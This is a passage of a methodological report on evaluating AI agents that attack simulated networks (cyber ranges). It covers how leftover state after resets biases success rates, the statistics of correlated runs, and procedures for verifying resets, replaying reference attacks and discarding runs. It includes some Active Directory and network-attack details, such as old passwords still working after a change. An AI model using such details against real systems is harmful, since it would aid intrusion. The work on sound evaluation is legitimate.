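Residue can also make a result less precise without changing the average success rate. Suppose residue makes a run succeed 44% of the time after a success and 14% after a failure. The long-run rate is still 20%, but successes tend to come in groups.

The correlation between neighbouring runs, ρ, is the difference between those two rates, here 0.30. If only the previous run matters, the correlation is ρ² between runs two places apart, ρ³ between runs three places apart, and so on. Let *v* be the variance of a single run's result. The variance of the average over *n* runs is then

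(*v* / *n*) × [1 + 2(1 − 1/*n*)ρ + 2(1 − 2/*n*)ρ² + …]

In a long series, the fractions 1/*n* and 2/*n* become negligible, and the bracket approaches 1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ), which equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Separate runs would have a variance of *v* divided by their number. The number of separate runs that would give the same precision, called the effective sample size, is therefore

*n*(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

| Correlation between neighbouring runs | Effective size of ten runs | Effective size of 100 runs |
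|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 33 |

For ten runs, the formula slightly underestimates the effective number of independent runs. The full sum gives 5.8 instead of 5.4 at a correlation of 0.3, and 3.8 instead of 3.3 at 0.5.

The formula is valid only if the average success rate is constant and the correlation between runs fades at a steady pace. Neither invented case meets these conditions, because once the notes exist or the service is broken, the success rate changes permanently for every later run. An evaluator who applied the formula to the first case would report a wider margin of error around 42%, although the true rate is 20%.

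The correlation is also hard to estimate. With ten separate runs, the standard error is roughly 0.3, so the evaluator could hardly distinguish no correlation from a strong one. The correlation can even be negative, for example if a successful attack locks an account that the next agent needs. The formula then gives an effective sample size larger than the actual number of runs. This correctly describes the precision of the average, but the range still contains leftover state.

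An evaluator who counts connected runs as one unit does not need an estimate. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay, this turned 400 runs into 200 pairs. Ten runs on one range with an unreliable reset would count as one series. To measure how much the results vary, the evaluator would need several series on separate ranges.

### Randomised order and run number

Randomising the order in which the models run stops one model from always benefiting from state the other left behind. Even strict alternation greatly reduces the gap between them. In the first invented case, if A and B alternate for 20 runs, starting with A, A averages 4.9 successes and B averages 5.1, a gap of 0.2. The gap was 1.6 when all of A's runs came first.

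Neither method corrects the success rates themselves. Both models appear to succeed about half the time, although their true rate is 20%. Sharing a range can also hide a real difference between models, because a weak model can use a strong model's notes. If the weaker model could never find the backup account's password by itself, its later successes would be due to the other model's notes.

Swapping the order of two runs can show whether one affects the other. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay, the first run's effect on the second disappeared when the second ran first. Because the actions in both runs were fixed, the effect could only have come from the first run. With a language model, whose choices vary, the evaluator has to compare averages over many swaps.

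Evaluators can also check whether the success rate changes with the run number. In the first invented case, the rate rises from 20% in the first run to 55% in the tenth. But a single series of ten runs is too short to show the rise, since the expected number of successes is 1.7 in the first five runs and 2.6 in the last five.

The trend is easier to see across several series of trials. On MHBench, an evaluator could compare the first trial in each of the 40 environments with the fifth. If every environment behaved like the first invented case, about eight of the first trials and 17 of the fifth trials would succeed. The evaluator has to use the order in which the trials ran, which may differ from their numbers in the results file.

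A trend in success rates can have causes other than leftover state, such as an ageing baseline or a busier server. Leftover state can also produce no trend if its effects cancel out, for instance when surviving notes help later agents but a damaged service hinders them.

### Comparing fresh and reset ranges

The most direct test of a reset method compares the same model on two kinds of range. In the fresh group, each run starts on newly built machines. In the reset group, each run starts on machines that an agent has attacked and the operator has then reset. All the machines should come from the same saved images, or the comparison will also measure differences between builds. The evaluator should mix runs from the two groups at random over the test period, so that a slow server or a change to the model affects both.

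The required number of runs follows from the variation in each group. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two true success rates, and *m* the number of runs in each group. The difference between the measured rates has a standard error of

√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *m*}

By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, called 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *m* gives

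*m* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 20% and 40%, this is 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 runs in each group.

| True rate on fresh ranges | True rate on reset ranges | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |

Ten runs in each group are too few to show that state left after a reset doesn't affect success rates. If the true rates are 20% and 40%, the normal approximation gives only a 17% chance of a significant result. An exact test, which is more suitable for such small numbers, has about a 6% chance of producing one. If both groups succeed in two of ten runs, the measured difference is zero, but the margin of error is about 35 percentage points in either direction, so leftover state could still be more than doubling the success rate.

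At 75 minutes a run, 160 runs take 200 hours on a single range, not counting builds and resets. The language model would cost up to $2,400, based on Singer and colleagues' highest cost of $15 a run.

These numbers assume that the runs within each group are independent. Runs in the reset group won't be independent if they all follow one another on one range with a faulty reset. With a correlation of 0.3 between consecutive runs, that group would need about 150 runs to match the precision of 80 independent ones.

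A better design uses many ranges and runs a short series on each. The first runs form the fresh group, and the runs after one or more resets form the reset group. A longer series can reduce the total number of runs needed. In the first invented case, the success rate is only 28% in the second run, and distinguishing this from 20% would take about 440 ranges with two runs each, or 880 runs. By the tenth run the rate is 55%, so about 27 ranges with ten runs each, or 270 runs, would be enough. A longer series helps less if the residue has its full effect at once or disappears after one run.

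Few evaluators have the resources to run such an experiment for every reset method. Technical checks before each run take fewer resources and can find a broken service or a leftover file directly, but they can't measure how much an undetected leftover would change the success rate.

### Evidence from software testing

Programmers have studied a similar problem in automated software tests, though their findings are only an analogy for cyber ranges. A project may run thousands of small tests one after another, and some use data that earlier tests can change. *Flaky* tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. According to *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025), earlier studies found that the results of a significant share of flaky tests depend on the order in which the tests run.

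The paper distinguishes two kinds of order-dependent test, which resemble the two invented cases. A "victim" passes alone but fails after another test, the "polluter", changes the data they share. An agent that meets a service broken by an earlier run is in the same position. A "brittle" test fails alone and passes only after a "state-setter" prepares the data. In an example from a JavaScript testing library, the first test displays a greeting, and the second passes only because the first has run. The equivalent in a range is an agent that succeeds only with its predecessor's notes.

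A third kind of test, called a "cleaner", can conceal the fault. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) describes cleaners as tests that restore the shared data if they run between the polluter and the victim. In a range, an agent might reboot the file server as part of its attack, which would restart a service that an earlier agent had crashed. The crash would then affect some runs but not others, and a simple comparison of early and late runs could miss it.

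The analogy to software testing has limits. Programmers can often identify a victim test by running it once alone, because its result depends mainly on the shared data. An agent may fail even on a clean range, so one repeat reveals little about whether leftover state caused a failure. Software tests also take little enough time and computing that programmers can run them in many different orders.

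### Evidence from web agents

Web-agent benchmarks are a closer analogy, because they involve language models and services that keep their data. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and GitLab. According to *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), WebArena judges an agent by the state of the website after the task. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) notes that all tasks on a site share one container, so any change an agent makes is visible in every later task. Agents working at the same time can also interfere with each other. WebArena's official advice is to reset the containers after each run of the whole benchmark.

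A reset between agent runs keeps one agent's changes from affecting the next agent, but changes made during a task can still affect later tasks in the same run. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) automates the reset before the next agent starts, which restores an edited user profile, for example, to its original text. *Environment Maps* (2026) resets the containers before each evaluation run and reports that its baseline agent completed 14.2% of the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.9% to 16.7%. That interval treats the 812 results as independent, so the real uncertainty could be larger if earlier tasks changed the outcome of later ones.

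*WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent its own copy of the website. It tested three task groups in which agents change site data, and compared the scores with published results from the original WebArena.

| Model and task group | Original WebArena | WebServ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shop | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, GitLab | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| OpenAI o3, shop | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI o3, GitLab | 46.7% | 46.7% |

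WebServ also changed how agents see and operate the pages, so the improvements don't measure leakage. Lu and colleagues attribute them to the new interface. When they removed only its visual cues, such as signs that an element is clickable, GPT-4o's GitLab score fell from 43.3% to 23.3%. To isolate the effect of shared websites, they would have to compare agents that share a site with agents that don't, using the same interface for both.

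WebArena's map and Wikipedia tasks could serve as a control, since agents only read those sites. If leftover changes make success rates depend on task order, the effect should appear on the shop and GitLab sites but not on the map and Wikipedia sites. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

### The lack of direct measurements in cyber ranges

A brief literature search found no study that compares agents' success rates on fresh and reset machines in cyber ranges. The nearest case is AISI's July 2026 incident, in which later agents used accounts and artefacts that an earlier agent had left online. The exercise compared an existing range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models, so the leftover accounts and artefacts could have affected both the models' scores and the comparison between the ranges. AISI's public summary doesn't give success rates with and without them, so it's unclear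 whether they helped later agents complete the challenge.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives each trial its own workspace and target machines, and cleans up afterwards, to prevent leakage between trials. Its software also records whether a run ended in success, a timeout or a login failure, which helps separate an agent's failures from faults in the range. But because every trial gets new targets, the results can't show how much reusing targets would have changed the scores.

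## Checking that a reset worked

A reset can finish without an error and still leave changes from the previous run, for example when vSphere reverts the file server but not its independent disk. The operator therefore has to test the range itself before the next agent starts. Disk checks come before the machines are started, because starting a machine changes its disk. Domain checks come before logon tests, because a failed logon is hard to interpret until the operator knows that the domain works.

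| Step | Detects | Misses | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare each disk with the baseline while the machine is off | Added, altered and missing files | Memory and anything stored elsewhere | Files that change at every start |
| 2. Start the hosts and wait until they are ready | Machines and services that don't start | Services that run with the wrong data | Slow starts on a busy server |
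| 3. Probe every service the task needs | Blocked routes, and open routes that should be closed | Extra accounts and files | Probes that trigger the firewall |
| 4. Test replication, trust and clocks | Controllers that disagree, broken machine accounts, wrong times | Passwords that expire during the run | Values that controllers don't replicate |
| 5. Try planted and old credentials | Changed passwords and locked accounts | Credentials that nobody recorded | Lockouts caused by the test |
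| 6. Confirm that outside stores are empty | Notes, blocks and records from earlier runs | Stores that nobody listed | Background events and late log entries |

### Comparing disks

The operator should compare disks from the hypervisor, because the last agent may have installed software that hides files from programs inside the guest. The list of disks should come from each machine's configuration, because a list copied from the snapshot would leave out the independent disk again.

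If a revert replaces the overlay, the new overlay should be empty and the base disk should still have its original checksum. If the operator copies whole disks back, QEMU's `qemu-img compare` can test whether each copy has the same contents as the original. Reading every disk in full takes several minutes, but with overlays the operator can check the base disks once a day and only the overlays before each run.

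Two rebuilds are never byte-identical, so after a rebuild the operator has to compare individual files. Many will differ for harmless reasons. Windows, for example, writes to its event logs and registry at every start. To find these files, the operator can start the clean baseline several times without an agent and list what changes. The list of files to ignore should be narrow, because ignoring a whole log folder would hide notes that an agent saved there, and ignoring the registry files would hide a program that the agent set to run at startup. Comparing individual registry entries avoids the second problem.

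Checksums can also show whether a snapshot restores the same state each time. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes such a test for AgentCE-Bench, an agent benchmark with a much smaller state than a network of virtual machines has. The researchers restored five clones from each snapshot and compared their checksums. The clones matched in all 144 tests, which covered 108 different states. But this method can't detect state that the snapshot leaves out, because all five clones lack it.

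An operator who cleans machines in place needs a record of each machine's state before its first use. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that creates containers for training coding agents and can reuse the containers that grade the agents' work. The service records each grading container's code, installed packages, system and home folders, environment settings, time zone and processes. After each grading, it restores this state or deletes the container. It checks only what it recorded, so other residue can remain. However, it reuses each container at most eight times.

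### Testing hosts and services

The operator then starts the machines in the right order and runs the readiness tests. The operator can set a sensible time limit by timing several clean starts. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* used a fixed wait instead, letting its 37-machine network settle for half an hour after each restore. With two-hour runs, the wait took up a fifth of the total time. A fixed wait is simple, but it doesn't show whether every service has started.

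The same researchers meant every machine to run a monitoring program, but the attacker's entry machine didn't have one. Nobody noticed during the evaluation, which produced data from 134 runs. Comparing the network with its own baseline would probably not have revealed this, since the program was missing the whole time. An operator could find this kind of fault by comparing the machines that report to the monitoring server with those listed in the range's design.

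Like the readiness tests, each probe should start from the machine that will use the service, because the firewall may block the attacker machine but not the management network. The probes should also confirm that closed routes are closed, such as the attacker machine's direct route to the file server. In one check, Yan and colleagues found that all six containers labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it, because only a modified version of their software installed the blocking rules. These tests should use a few single connections, since a full port scan could trigger the firewall's automatic blocking and break a working range.

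The check can also cover processor limits, memory and the time zone. Yan and colleagues' software compares these with the declared settings before grading. Such settings can affect scores. Of 500 reference solutions to programming tasks, 15 received different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when the researchers blocked outbound traffic.

### Testing the domain, credentials and outside stores

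The usual replication report may not show a USN rollback, so the operator should test replication with a real change. For example, the operator can edit the description of a test account on DC1, look for the new text on DC2, and then repeat the test in the other direction. After the rollback from 1,000 to 800 described earlier, DC2 would ignore DC1's change 801 and the test would fail. If DC1 has already passed 1,000, the test succeeds even though older differences remain, so the operator also has to compare the accounts and their last password change dates on the two controllers. Last-logon times and counts of failed logons normally differ because each controller keeps its own. The operator can check SYSVOL replication with a small test file in that folder.

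PowerShell's `Test-ComputerSecureChannel` command tests a machine's trust with the domain. The operator should compare each machine's clock with DC1's, because a range kept at an old date would always fail a comparison with the real time. None of these tests shows whether the backup account's password will expire during the next run, so the operator has to look up its expiry date.

The backup account's baseline password should work with both controllers, and any password the last agent set should fail. The operator should test both over the network, since the workstation may accept a cached logon without contacting a controller. After in-place cleanup, the agent's password may still work for a while because Windows domains, by default, accept a user's previous password for up to an hour in logons that use NTLM, the protocol they used before Kerberos. The next agent could also use that password,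 so the operator should wait until it stops working. Testing the passwords from the last run is usually enough, and trying those from many earlier runs could lock the account.

The final step is to check every outside store, such as the firewall's block list, the control server and the agent's saved notes. After a reset, these stores should still contain any clues that the builder planted. New log entries aren't always residue from the last run. The Crate network, for example, produced events even without agents or simulated users, mostly from Windows Defender and the mail server. The operator can ignore entries that also appear after a clean start, but should investigate any that contain the last run's account names or addresses.

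### The marker test

The six checks can miss a store that nobody thought of. A marker test can reveal such a store by tracing where data from a run goes. The operator writes a unique, harmless string into every known store, resets the range and searches for any strings that remain. Each string should contain a random part and the name of its original location, such as `mk-8f2d61-web` for the web server.

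Suppose the example range copies its logs to a central log server, which nobody included in the reset. The operator believes the reset covers everything else, including the file server's second disk, the firewall and the evaluation software. The operator writes the markers, then searches for them before and after the reset.

| Where the operator looks | How the marker got there | Before the reset | After the reset |
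|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker machine | A note in the agent's folder | Found | Gone |
| Web server | A request that the server logs | Found | Gone |
| File server, second disk | A file beside the target document | Found | Gone |
| Workstation | The name of a running process | Found | Gone |
| Both domain controllers | The description of a test account | Found | Gone |
| Firewall | A blocked address that no machine uses | Found | Gone |
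| Evaluation software | A note in its database | Found | Gone |
| Log server | A copy of the web server's log entry | Found | **Found** |

The surviving string ends in `web`, so it came from the web server's log, even though that log is now clean. A password in that log would also have reached the log server. The operator can add the log server to the reset and repeat the test with new strings.

The search before the reset is an essential control. If it misses the marker on the log server, perhaps because the server compresses old entries, then not finding the marker there after the reset doesn't show that the reset removed it. The search can also cause a false alarm by leaving the marker in a command history or query log. Searching the disks from the hypervisor while the machines are off avoids this.

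Markers show whether a reset removes additions, but the reset must also undo deletions and edits. To check this, the operator should delete one harmless baseline file and edit another before the reset, then confirm that the reset restores both. In the AgentCE-Bench test, the researchers raised a counter, changed a grid cell and deleted the last message in each of 15 saved states. Their comparison detected all 45 changes.

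A full marker test takes too long to repeat before every run. It is most useful when the operator adopts a reset method or adds a machine, service or log destination. A pass covers only the stores the operator searched.

### Replaying a reference attack

A range can pass all these checks and still be impossible to solve, for example if an update has fixed the planted weakness. Replaying a reference attack tests the whole route. If the replay script records each step, the evaluator can see where the attack fails. In the example, the attack fails at the web server if an address is blocked, and at the file server logon if a password has changed.

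The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Inspect Cyber* introduces an open-source package for this kind of test. AISI had used the package internally for several months, including on ranges that simulate Active Directory. An evaluator supplies the script in a solution variant of the task. The function `verify_solutions()` then runs the script and scores the result in the usual way, without calling a language model. According to AISI's *Configuration Validation*, any score below perfect may mean that the task is misconfigured. It reports that a change in Kali Linux once made many evaluations impossible to solve, and that automatic solution tests would have caught the problem early.

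The guide also recommends that scripts avoid privileged knowledge of the task. If the script in the example already contained the backup account's password, it would succeed even after an agent had deleted the configuration file. The script has to read the password from the file, as an agent would.

Residue from an earlier run can also make a broken range pass its checks. Cached packages or a manual change can make a set-up appear to work when the recorded steps are incomplete, so *HerAgent* (2026), a system that prepares software environments for coding agents, reruns its finished set-up steps in a clean container. On the example network, a reference attack might succeed only because an earlier agent's script is still in the upload folder. The evaluator should therefore develop the attack on fresh machines and replay it only after the other checks have passed.

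Tests in *RangeFactory* show how much replaying an attack can add to checks of hosts and services. *RangeFactory* builds networks by combining known vulnerabilities, then has a language model try the complete attack with instructions for exploiting each one. Of 200 candidate networks, 190 passed the environment checks, but the model completed the attack in only 89 on its first attempt and in another 31 after guided retries. The remaining 70 had no demonstrated route. Resetting a network that already worked should cause far fewer failures, because these were new combinations. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that a network is broken, since a second model solved 12 of 150 networks that the first had failed to solve.

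Even a fixed script can fail on a correctly reset range if one of its exploits is unreliable. If the script fails 5% of the time on clean machines and the attempts are independent, it will fail twice in a row only 0.25% of the time. The evaluator can therefore reset the range and run the script once more before looking for a fault.

A successful replay shows that the intended route is open, but not that it is the only one. If a domain administrator's session were left open on the workstation, the script would still succeed, and so would an agent that skipped most of the task. Tests that should fail can reveal some of these shortcuts. Before training, Yan and colleagues check that each programming task accepts its reference solution and rejects an empty one. This check rejected two tasks that accepted the empty solution. On a range, a script that does nothing should score zero, and an ordinary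 user on the workstation should not be able to open the target document.

The replay changes the range much as an agent would, so the operator has to reset it again. This second reset must include the attacker machine, where the next agent might otherwise find the solution script, and outside stores such as the firewall and the log server. The operator then repeats the disk comparison, readiness tests and outside-store check, but not the replay, which would require a third reset.

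If a replay and a reset each take ten minutes, replaying before each of ten runs adds 200 minutes. Replaying only before the first run and after the last adds 40 minutes, including the reset before the final replay. But if the final replay fails, the evaluator has to question all ten runs, which could total up to 750 minutes if each run has a 75-minute limit.

### What published ranges report

Published descriptions usually give more detail about how a range works than about how its builders check a reset. *AgentCyberRange* reports that its software resets the task state between runs and waits until the targets are ready, but it doesn't describe a check that the reset worked.

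Such a check would matter because the benchmark scores attacks inside a network by looking for a file that the agent writes to a fixed location after taking over a host. The example prompt gives file names that identify the range but not the run, so a file that survived a reset could earn the next agent credit for a host it never attacked. The single-attempt scores are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests 41 scored targets. If so, one leftover file would add about 2.4 percentage points to the score. New containers for each trial should prevent this, and running an attack script that does nothing would confirm that they do. Putting a different random value in the file for each run would also make old files harmless.

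*RangeFactory* gives stronger evidence that its ranges can be solved, since at least one attack was completed on each of the 1,148 ranges it kept. But those attacks took place while the ranges were being built. For the later evaluation, the paper specifies a fresh agent context for each run, which clears the agent's conversation but not the machines. A reader also needs to know whether each run gets new containers and what the evaluators check before the run starts.

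The public documentation for other agent benchmarks has similar gaps. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed ten protocols, including OSWorld, a test of agents that operate desktop computers. OSWorld reverts its virtual machine before each task, but its documentation doesn't specify whether the reset covers services outside the machine. The documentation for WorkArena, a test of office tasks, describes cleanup but no check that everything returned to its original state. Six of the ten protocols don't specify what happens to unfinished operations when a run ends. The teams may carry out checks that they don't describe publicly.

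The builder of a range could publish the reference attack so that other evaluators can test their own copies of the range, as long as agents can't read the attack. Inspect Evals' *Cybench* similarly includes solution variants for some of its capture-the-flag challenges and recommends running them with `verify_solutions()`.

### What to record for each run

A record of each reset lets an evaluator trace a fault discovered weeks later. The table shows a record for the seventh run on the example network.

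| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline version | Version 4, saved on 1 March, with a checksum for each disk |
| Reset method and scope | Revert of all six machines while off; firewall, log server and evaluation software cleared |
| Reset attempts | Two; the file server didn't start after the first |
| Check results | All six passed at 09:40; the last successful replay was before run 5 |
| Run order | Seventh on copy B, after a run by model A |
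| Versions | Agent software, model, hypervisor and check scripts |
| Unfinished effects | One queued job on the monitoring server, cancelled and confirmed |

The baseline can change unexpectedly. A technical accident once wiped the entire Crate network, and the researchers had to restore some later additions by hand because the available snapshots lacked them. After such a repair, the evaluator should give the baseline a new version number, even if the network seems unchanged.

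The scripts that check a reset need version numbers too, because they can contain faults. An earlier build of Yan and colleagues' software could report a failed command as successful, and their records don't show how often this happened. The evaluator should also record failed resets, because recording only successful ones would make the method look more reliable than it is.

Casheekar and Tangirala propose a separate record of unfinished effects, meaning anything that may still change after a run. Each entry identifies the operation, the system that controls it, its latest confirmed status and any way it could reach another run. Entries can come from an agent's own report, but an empty report doesn't show that nothing remains.

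### A rule for discarding runs

Evaluators should decide which runs to discard before they see any scores. Otherwise, they may examine disappointing results more closely than good ones. Suppose two of ten runs succeed, and the evaluator searches only the eight failures for residue. If two of those are contaminated, discarding them raises the success rate from 20% to 25%, even if the two successes were contaminated too.

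A written rule could include these decisions:

| Event | Decision |
|---|---|
| A check fails before the run | Reset again; rebuild after three failed attempts |
| The hypervisor or the model service fails during the run | Discard the run and repeat it |
| The scoring software fails | Score the saved evidence again, or repeat the run |
| The agent crashes a service or locks an account | Keep the result |
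| The agent refuses, stops early or runs out of time | Keep the result |
| A later check finds residue | Discard every run since that store last passed, and repeat them |

*RangeFactory* similarly repeats runs after infrastructure failures, but counts refusals, early stops and exhausted budgets as failures by the agent. Li and colleagues also don't count a score of zero as a failed attempt if an infrastructure or scoring error caused it.

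The last decision in the table applies even when the transcript shows no use of the residue. Suppose one agent's notes were available in ten later runs, and four of those runs succeeded, three with the help of the notes. Discarding only those three would leave one success in seven runs, or 14%. But some of the three might have succeeded without the notes, so this figure could be too low. Discarding all ten runs avoids having to guess how many would have.

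The rule can also list residue that the evaluator will tolerate, such as a few extra lines in a log that agents can't read. If the evaluator discards runs because of other residue, it should publish the number discarded for each model, the reasons, and the success rate with and without those runs.
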